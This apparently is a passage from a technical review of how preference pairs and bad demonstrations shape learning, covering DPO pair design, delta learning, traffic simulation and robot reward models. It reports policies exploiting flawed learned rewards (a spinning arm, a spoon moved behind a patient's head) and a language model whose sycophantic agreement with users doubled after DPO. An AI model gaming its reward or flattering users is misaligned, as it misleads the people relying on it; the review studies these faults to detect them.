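Let r be the judge's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, e the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and p the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs both have r = 1. In the first, the answers differ by a short correction, with e = 20 and p = 2, and the DCRM is .010. In the second, the answers share little wording, with e = 400 and p = 60, and the DCRM is .0005. The quality gap is the same, but a model could learn many things from the second pair besides what makes the chosen answer better.

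Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B on three kinds of pair. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark.

| Training pairs | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| LLaMA-2's own answers, judged | 16.8 | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| Gemma and Mistral, judged | 11.5 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 9.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

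The last two rows use the same answers and differ only in the labels. Always labeling Gemma's answer as preferred left the model worse than before training on two of the three measures. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the model also used more of them after training. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most, five were emoji tokens, and most of the others were formatting marks.

A similar fault appeared when people supplied the chosen answers. Huang and Goyal paired human solutions to GSM8K problems with LLaMA-2's own attempts, always using the attempts as the rejected answers. Training on these pairs lowered accuracy from 23.9 to 18.2 per cent. The human solutions contained more digits, and the trained model tended to repeat sentences full of nonsensical calculations. Correct expert demonstrations can therefore make poor chosen answers if the easiest way to tell them from the rejected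 ones is unrelated to correctness.

Across the datasets, DCRM correlated at .59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with .43 for the judge's margin alone. DCRM's correlation with improvement on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations, was only .20. Choosing pairs by DCRM also helped, but part of the gain came from having more answers to choose from. With the same pool of Gemma and Mistral answers, LLaMA-2 reached a corrected win rate of 16.2 per cent when pairs were chosen by the largest judge's margin and 16.8 per cent when they were chosen by the highest DCRM.

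### Ranking a model's own traffic scenes

*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) compares the two kinds of pair in simulated traffic rather than language. Its starting model generates eight seconds of movement for up to 128 road users. Tian and Goel used the model to generate 64 versions of each recorded scene, then ranked them by optimal transport distance from what the people in the recording did, based on five features including collisions and speed. The 16 nearest versions became the chosen examples and the 16 farthest became the rejected ones.

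In this design, the human demonstration serves as a reference point and is never part of a pair. The usual approach marks the demonstration as chosen and every sample from the model as rejected, however realistic the sample is. Tian and Goel tested both approaches with 16 pairs per scene, scoring realism on a scale where higher is more realistic. The starting model scored .721, and the model trained on ranked samples scored .739. The model trained with all samples rejected scored .720, which was no improvement over the starting model.

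Their explanation is that the starting model had learned from the same demonstrations and already gave them a much higher probability than its own samples. Further training raised that probability but hardly changed which samples the model favoured. The rejected samples in the ranked pairs also mattered, since cloning only the nearest samples gave .723.

Tian and Goel also report that the model trained on ranked samples gave the better sample a higher probability in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 52 per cent for the usual approach. They used their own distance measure to decide which sample was better, so this figure mainly shows that the model learned the labels. The realism score is a fairer test, but it isn't fully independent because it uses the same features as the distance. The choice of features mattered a great deal, since training made the traffic less realistic when the distance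 used only progress or only comfort.

### Pairs of two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a strong model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two weak answers. They hypothesize that training on some natural pairs improves a model beyond the level of the chosen answer, even though cloning that answer would not help the model or would make it worse.

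Geng and colleagues first tested this by counting bold headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 5.9 per answer. Cloning answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings barely changed it. The model learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers, but the pairs didn't limit how far it moved in that direction.

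In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues also used. The chosen answers all came from one small model, and the rejected ones all came from the next smaller model in the same family. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
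| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The original pairs used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of judgements by GPT-4o. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's answers to Qwen 1.5B's worked as well without either. When GPT-4o labelled the same Qwen answers, it agreed with the size-based labels 80.5 per cent of the time, and training on its labels gave a similar average score of 62.9.

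The small models were weak on average but not at everything. Qwen 3B scored 63.1 on a test of advanced mathematics on which Tülu scored 31.2, so Tülu could have learned better mathematics from some of the chosen answers. That explanation is less likely for GSM8K, where training on the weakest pairs raised Tülu from 76.0 to 79.8 even though the models that wrote those pairs scored 66.2 and 39.2.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier, which they represent as a direction in a high-dimensional space. The closer this direction is to the true one, the more accurate the classifier. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. When the student and teachers are unrelated, their errors point in nearly unrelated directions, so the reliable benefit of the move comes from the teachers' difference in accuracy.

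For example, suppose two teachers are right 60 and 53 per cent of the time, a student is right 70.5 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Moving the student by a tenth of the difference between the teachers raises its accuracy to 70.8 per cent. Moving it by half the difference lowers its accuracy to 68.8 per cent, because the teachers' errors outweigh the useful part of the difference. The proof therefore guarantees an improvement only for a limited amount of training. Two models from the same family may also share errors, which would weaken the argument.

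### Do the findings conflict?

Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect answers much better than the chosen ones, but their own formula allows it. They show that, if the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref × (chosen frequency / rejected frequency)^(1/β).

This policy also minimises the KL objective of Hoang and colleagues with α = 1, plus β times the divergence from the reference model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the chosen source 40 per cent and the rejected source 30. Cloning the chosen source would lower the model to 40 per cent. With β = 1, the formula gives 70 per cent. With β = .1, it raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power and gives 99 per cent. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but Geng and colleagues found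 a change in the same direction.

The same arithmetic applies if the sources differ in how often they use emojis. A habit that appears in 40 per cent of the chosen answers and 30 per cent of the rejected ones would rise from 60 to 99 per cent of the model's answers. This may explain why a fixed label worked for Geng and colleagues and failed for Huang and Goyal. Two Qwen models are probably more alike in style than Gemma and Mistral, so more of the difference between the Qwen models is in quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes experiments that could test this using pairs labelled by model size, from models of several sizes and families, instead of a judged mix from many models.

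The studies largely agree on the effect of the gap in quality between the answers. Geng and colleagues found that a larger gap helped up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale and made little difference after that. Pan and colleagues found little benefit from widening the gap, but their gaps may already have been past such a threshold, although they used a different scale.

Studies disagree more about the quality of the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues found that it mattered until the chosen answer matched the level of the model being trained, and that further improvement added little to the average over 11 benchmarks. Pan and colleagues found large gains from better chosen answers, mainly on AlpacaEval 2. When they held the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers roughly constant, the gains on their three other reported benchmarks were 0.7 to 3.1 points. They did not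 report how their low-quality answers compared with the model's own, so some of those gains may come from replacing answers worse than the model's, where Geng and colleagues also expect quality to matter.

Training can even do harm when both the chosen and rejected answers are very good. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter relatives, Tülu became worse than before training. Training lowered the probabilities of both answers, and since both were much better than Tülu's own, this moved the model away from good behaviour. Bounded DPO might help here because it limits how far the chosen answer's probability can fall. It is less suitable when both answers are weak, since its proven optimum for a single pair is to give the chosen answer every time.

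### Later tests

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, describes delta learning as part of a full training recipe. Cloning existing answers was no longer effective, so the developers paired those answers with even worse ones and trained on the difference between the two.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) examines how preferred and rejected answers differ in mathematics problems. Its experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, using all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. Training the model to prefer one wrong answer to another still improved it, and the best combination beat the worst by only 1.1 points. So a correct final answer accounts for little of what the model learns from such pairs. Geng and colleagues lost their gains when they reversed the labels, but this reversed every difference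 between their two sources, including the quality of the reasoning as well as which final answer was right.

A model trained this way can pick up unwanted traits along with higher quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Its preference data include 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer is always preferred to a 0.6-billion-parameter one's, and another 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT judge. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. Training on only the first set of pairs produced more of this behaviour than training on only the second.

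## How a bad set misleads, and how to test for it

A robot's bad set, like the preference pairs for Olmo 3, can teach things nobody intended, even when every label looks reasonable. These faults have different causes, and a test that finds one often misses the others.

### Hazards that the bad set leaves out

In the cup table, both operators throw the cup in 1 per cent of steps, so throwing scores 0. Suppose instead that the careless operator throws it in only 0.01 per cent of steps and spills in 39.99 per cent. Throwing then scores ln(1/0.01), or 4.61. This small change in the careless operator's behaviour gives throwing the highest score in the table, above carrying the cup level, which still scores 1.57.

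How much this matters depends on the repulsion weight α. The table shows how often a policy would throw the cup if it reached the optimum of the ContraDICE objective without movement constraints.

| α | Throws, if they make up .01 of the bad set | Throws, if they make up .0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .01 | .01 |
| .2 | .008 | .025 |
| .5 | .004 | .26 |
| .8 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

At α = .5, the robot would throw the cup in about a quarter of its steps, because the bad demonstrations don't include throwing. ContraDICE's final cloning stage would limit the throwing, since it copies only recorded actions and few of those are throws. A policy that learns by trial and error isn't restricted to recorded actions.

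A bad set can lack an action by chance. Suppose a careless operator throws a cup in 1 per cent of steps, and steps are independent. A bad set of 200 steps will contain no throws 13 per cent of the time. Finding none in 200 steps shows only that the true rate is probably below about 1.5 per cent.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. In most training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions shrank along with the distance between them. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference keeps changing in the same direction while the distance grows again. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so it was higher when the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head than when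 it fed the patient.

To test for missing coverage, the owner can invent kinds of bad behaviour that the set lacks and score them. For the cup robot, these might include throwing the cup, dropping it, carrying it at full speed and setting it down half off the table. Each should score below every good run. A run that ends behind the head would have exposed the feeding robot's fault immediately. It is safer to use complete runs, either simulated or acted out with a plastic cup, because edited recordings can contain states that no robot could reach.

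If throwing scores too high, the owner can add examples of it to the bad set. A more general remedy is to mix random actions into the bad set. Suppose a tenth of the set is steps drawn evenly from the four kinds. Throwing then scores −.92 instead of 4.61. Carrying level scores 1.43 and spilling scores −3.65, almost the same as before. But random actions lower the score of every step that is rare in the good set, including useful ones.

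### Features that have nothing to do with quality

In the earlier case, every careful run uses a white cup and every careless run a red one, so a reward model can separate the runs by spilling, by colour or by both. Let q be the part of the difference in fitted return that comes from spilling, and n the part from colour. The training pairs constrain only the sum q + n. The table gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the careful run is better, for two rewards with the same sum.

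| Reward | Training pair | Both cups the same colour | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 3, n = 1 | .98 | .95 | .88 |
| q = 1, n = 3 | .98 | .73 | .12 |

The two rewards have the same training loss and would be equally accurate on held-out pairs with the original colours. Both also rank the careful run higher when the cups are the same colour. Only the pair with swapped colours shows that the second reward responds more to colour than to spilling.

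Which reward the model learns depends partly on which feature is easier to pick up. For example, a red cup is visible in every image, but a spill may show up in only a few. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes this problem for robot policies. If a background texture always appears with an object, a policy may rely on the texture, even though the object's shape is a better guide to the right action.

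Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ran a swap test in simulation. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The table shows how often rewards learned from camera images ranked a pair of runs correctly.

| Task | Training colours | Swapped colours | Swapped, one reward for all four tasks | Swapped, one reward plus reasons |
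|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

The 5 per cent result in the pulling task is far worse than guessing, so the reward had learned to follow colour. Background colour had a similar effect in a pushing task. The preferred runs had a blue background and the others a grey one, and swapping the backgrounds cut accuracy to 23 per cent.

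Training one reward on all four tasks helped because the larger cube no longer had a single colour. This supports recording both operators with both cups. The last column adds a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ. If φ is the list that represents a run, the part of the run related to the reason is

(φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ.

Training makes this part account for the preference and pushes the rest of φ to give both runs the same reward. In a version that used object positions instead of images, attaching reasons to just a quarter of the pairs gave 78 per cent accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours, compared with 54 per cent for a reward trained on that task without reasons. However, software supplied the reasons in these tests, so they were more reliable than a tired annotator's would be.

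A nuisance feature can make a policy much worse even if the learned reward gives it little weight. Tien and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach for a target. In the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The arm learned to fold up and spin. Suppose the bonus is .05 per unit of speed, and speeds in the training runs stay below 2. Speed then adds less than .1 per step in those runs, but it adds 2.5 when the arm spins at 50 units. Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward's input greatly improved the policy. Removing irrelevant features didn't help the feeding robot, because its shortcut used the position of the spoon, which is relevant to the task.

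Length is another common nuisance feature. Suppose careful runs last 100 steps and careless ones 150. A reward of −.1 for every step gives returns of −10 and −15, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the careful run a 99 per cent probability of being preferred, even though this reward does nothing to discourage spilling. Comparing segments of equal length, as T-REX does, prevents the reward from separating runs by length alone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) discusses the same problem in language models and proposes that the reward for an answer should not change with irrelevant features such as length or style. The owner can check this by scoring pairs of equally good runs that differ in only one such feature, because their scores should be equal.

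### Two runs with the same beginning

Matching two recordings on everything except quality is hard. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, avoid the problem by branching from a single run. Their software picks a state in the run, takes different actions from there and compares the average rewards of the two continuations. For example, a car might get an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane. Everything before the branch is identical, so the difference in reward must come from what happens afterwards.

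The software searches for pairs that are short and similar but have very different rewards. It prioritises branches at points where the policy strongly favours some actions over others, and alternatives that earn more than the original run. Higher-earning alternatives are especially useful for finding faults, because a policy trained further on the reward is likely to move towards them. If a person can see that the higher-earning alternative is worse, the reward is wrong.

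Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a simulated burning building, using a neural network in place of a human reader. After training on the pairs, the network predicted the rewards of new runs better, but not perfectly. The method can therefore reveal a fault in the reward, but finding none doesn't show that the reward is sound. The method also needs a simulator or a robot that can restart from the same position.

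### Wrong labels

Suppose 30 per cent of the bad set is actually good. Carrying the cup level then makes up .7 × .10 + .3 × .48 = .214 of the set, and its score falls from 1.57 to .81. The score for spilling rises only from −3.66 to −3.32. The penalty for spilling stays strong, but the incentive to carry the cup level falls by about half. This shows up as a smaller gap between the scores of good and bad runs, which is easy to overlook because good runs still score higher.

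The opposite mistake is more harmful. If only 10 per cent of the good set is actually bad, the share of spills in the good set rises from .01 to .048, and the score for spilling goes from −3.66 to −2.09. A few extra spills change the score this much because the good set contains so few to begin with. Someone with limited time to check labels should therefore start with the good set.

To test the labels, a second person can relabel a random sample without seeing the original ones. If 30 per cent of the bad set is mislabelled, the chance that 20 random runs are all correctly labelled is less than one in a thousand. If all 20 labels hold up, the error rate is probably below 14 per cent. When the error rate c is known and the mislabelled runs resemble the good set, the owner can also correct the frequencies:

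true bad = (labelled bad − c × good) / (1 − c).

For carrying the cup level, this gives (.214 − .3 × .48) / .7, which recovers the original .10.

A second opinion won't help if both people make the same mistake, such as marking every slow run as bad. For the cup robot, weighing the water left in the cup would check the labels independently.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor test for label errors. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of imperfect annotator, including one who got 10 per cent of labels wrong at random and one who skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. The resulting policies were much worse, but held-out accuracy stayed high. The annotator who skipped poor pairs produced rewards at least as accurate as those from a perfect annotator. This suggests that comparisons between two poor runs are worth labelling.

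### A bad set that no longer fits the learner

Bad demonstrations become less informative as the robot improves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gradient that widens the gap between two returns is .27 when the gap is 1 but only .0025 when it is 6. Suppose the robot has stopped spilling but now sets the cup down hard enough to crack it. Its runs still easily beat the bad demonstrations, none of which shows a hard landing, so its score against them stays near the maximum while it continues to break cups.

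Adding the robot's own recent failures, as TW-CRL does, keeps the comparison useful. But a method that uses all of the robot's recent runs as bad examples will also penalize its successes. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in GAIL, where a classifier learns to tell the expert's runs from the policy's.

Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of expert and policy runs and so far detects only whether a run succeeded. If the expert always succeeds and the policy succeeds a share s of the time, the probability that a successful run came from the expert is 1 / (1 + s). This is 1 at the start, when the policy never succeeds, .67 when it succeeds half the time and .5 when it always succeeds. At that point, the classifier can improve only by learning expert habits that are irrelevant to the task. A policy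 without those habits can then lose reward even when it does the task correctly.

Żołna and colleagues measured the effect by removing the policy's successes from the negative examples. They used a simulated grid world where each task came with a written instruction. The table gives success rates with 1/64 of the demonstrations that plain cloning needed to solve each task.

| Task | GAIL | Successes removed | Mismatched instructions |
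|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object by its location | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

Removing successes requires knowing the outcome of every run. The second remedy avoids this by pairing the policy's runs with the wrong instructions. A run that ends at the yellow key is a success for "go to the yellow key" but almost always a failure for any other instruction. This remedy needs several tasks, so it can't be used for the cup robot, which has only one. The figures in the last column also include the effect of a second classifier that recognises finished demonstrations.

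The fault also appears in Tian and Goel's more recent work on traffic simulation, which uses a different method. Treating every sample from the model as a rejected example, however realistic, brought no improvement. When a negative set has this fault, performance typically rises at first and then stalls or becomes unstable. One can check for the fault by watching a random sample of the latest negative examples and counting the successes.

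### Recoveries that look like failures

Most recoveries occur in runs that have already gone wrong, so a method that looks for unusual behaviour may reject them. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method to find the good parts of flawed demonstrations. It assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones and identifies the runs that resemble the majority. For each part of the task, it then measures how far every run lies from these typical runs, relative to how much they vary. It discards the parts of runs with the largest average distances.

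Suppose the cup's tilt in the typical runs averages 0 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2. A recovery in which the tilt goes from 20 degrees to 10, 4 and then 0 has distances of 10, 5, 2 and 0 standard deviations. A cup that is starting to spill might go through the same tilts in reverse, so both runs would have an average distance of 4.25. Sojib and colleagues point out that a falling distance suggests recovery and a rising one suggests drift. But the published ranking uses only the average, so it can't distinguish these two runs.

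Scores based on frequency have the same problem. Turning the cup upright could make up .01 of the good set and .0001 of the bad set, the same shares as throwing in the earlier example. Mixing random actions into the bad set would then lower both scores. Someone has to look at the outcomes to know that throwing is a hazard and turning the cup upright is a useful correction.

The branching test works well here. The owner can score two continuations from the same tilted cup, one that brings it upright and one that lets it tip further. If the recovery scores lower, the owner should add recoveries to the good set or remove them from the bad one.

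### Better than the bad set, but not good

A policy that spills in 30 per cent of its steps is better than the careless operator, who spills in 39 per cent, but it spills 30 times as often as the careful one. Beating the bad set is therefore only a minimum standard. It is even weaker evidence of a good policy when every bad run is a gross failure, because the score may never have been tested on the difference between a success and a near miss.

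In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) plan to test a reward for an industrial arm that puts a cube in a container. The reward would measure how closely the final image resembles the ends of successful demonstrations. They plan to hold out failures and near misses and measure how often the reward accepts them. The near misses include a cube beside the container, a cube still in the gripper above it, and the wrong object inside it. The paper reports no results for the reward yet.

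Although the score lies between 0 and 1, Schaffer and colleagues warn that it isn't a calibrated probability of success. Its reliability also depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a threshold accepts 95 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures. The existing policy succeeds in 56 per cent of trials, so 92 per cent of the accepted runs would be successes. On a harder task with a 10 per cent success rate, only 51 per cent would be. Training on the accepted runs would then reinforce almost as many failures as successes.

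### A worked case: which distance predicts failure?

Before training with their distance-based reward, O'Mahoney and Havoutis checked whether distance from successful demonstrations predicted failure. They ran the original policy, recorded which runs failed and compared five possible scores by AUROC, the probability that a random failure gets a worse score than a random success. For example, if three failures have distances of 5, 4 and 2 and three successes have distances of 3, 1 and 1, the failure has the larger distance in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is .89, compared with .5 for guessing.

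The first two columns of figures in the table are for whole runs on the two physical tasks. The averages also include two sets of simulated tasks.

| Score | Pen lid | Network cable | Average, whole runs | Average, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest images, using the vision encoder | .66 | .94 | .82 | .67 |
| Same distance, after the language model | .66 | .76 | .57 | .51 |
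| Distance relative to the spread of the data | .59 | .86 | .71 | .58 |
| How improbable a generative model finds the image | .70 | .94 | .79 | .65 |
| Disagreement among 16 sampled movements | .51 | .54 | .58 | .51 |

How well the distance works depends heavily on where the software measures it. On one set of simulated tasks, the distance measured after the language model had an AUROC of .31, so failures usually looked more like the demonstrations than successes did. A reward based on that distance would have favoured failure, even though the same formula worked well with the vision encoder.

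The figures for single steps are more relevant to training, because the reward applies to each step, and they are lower for every score. Early in a run that later fails, the images often look the same as in a successful run. On the pen task, the chosen distance had a single-step AUROC of .56, which is little better than guessing. This fits the later results, where the distance reward helped much less on the pen task than on the cable task. Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, though, and O'Mahoney and Havoutis did not train policies with the other four scores to see whether a lower AUROC leads to a worse policy.

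The pen lid slips because of a weak grip, which the camera can't record. The feeding robot had a similar problem when Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the model could observe the food. More bad demonstrations would not help in such cases unless the recordings include what went wrong.

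Run length could also have inflated the results for whole runs. The images tend to move away from the demonstrations as a run continues, even when it succeeds. If failed runs lasted longer, they would have a larger average distance for that reason alone. A plot of successful and failed runs of one task shows the gap between them growing gradually, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Comparing runs at the same step on every task would show whether it is.

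A good average can also hide conditions in which the finished policy does badly. The distance had an AUROC of .84 on simulated tasks with altered conditions. But when the layout of the objects changed, success fell from 77.8 per cent with the original policy to 64.0 per cent after training. The simpler reward led to the same drop, so the distance wasn't the cause. O'Mahoney and Havoutis think the new layouts still looked familiar but required different movements. Results are therefore worth reporting separately for each condition.

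### A short test procedure

Before training, the owner should set aside some runs with known outcomes, including near misses, recoveries and pairs with swapped nuisance features. The first test should compare the full method with the same method without the bad set, tuning both with equal effort, to see whether the bad set helps at all. Detecting a small benefit takes many trials. With 50 trials each and success rates near 50 per cent, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be luck.

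The next step is to replace the bad set with an equal amount of random data, either a random sample of the unlabelled set or random actions. In the cup example, if the unlabelled set is half careful and half careless, carrying level scores .50 and spilling −3.00, so the comparison discourages spilling even though nobody has labelled a failure. With random actions split equally among the four kinds of step, the score depends only on how common each kind is in the good set, so grasping scores slightly higher than carrying the cup level. If the real bad set does no better than either replacement, labelling the failures added little. Hoang and colleagues drew their bad sets partly from random policies, so on those datasets random actions would be nearly the same as the original bad set.

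The owner should then train with several repulsion weights, such as 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and record what the policy does as well as its average score. If throwing becomes more common as the weight rises, the bad set probably contains too few throws. If the robot starts to tilt the cup in the opposite direction from the careless operator, the repulsion has pushed it past the expert's behavior. Without a simulator, the owner can at least recalculate the scores of the held-out runs at each weight.

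The next test is how well the learned reward ranks held-out runs. All segments from one run should be on the same side of the train-test split, or the model can score well by memorizing runs. It also helps to report accuracy separately for good-bad pairs, pairs of two bad runs, near misses and swapped pairs. The number of pairs can overstate the amount of data. Tien and colleagues tested their rewards on 1,770 pairs, but these came from only 60 runs.

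Their results also show why good rankings aren't enough. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward. The last two columns give the returns of both under the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned return, first policy | Learned return, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
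| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The held-out runs resembled the training runs, but the policies went on to behave in ways that neither set contained. The last step is therefore to train a policy on the score, preferably in simulation, and watch the runs that score highest. If one is plainly bad, the owner should compare its score with a known good run's. If the bad run scores higher, the reward is at fault, as it was in all three of these tasks. A lower score suggests that the policy hasn't finished learning or that its training has failed.

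When Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from the training data, it found ways to exploit the penalty as well, and performance got worse. The owner can instead label the bad runs that scored highest, add them to the bad set and train the reward again. The new policy then needs the same inspection, because it may have found a different fault in the reward.
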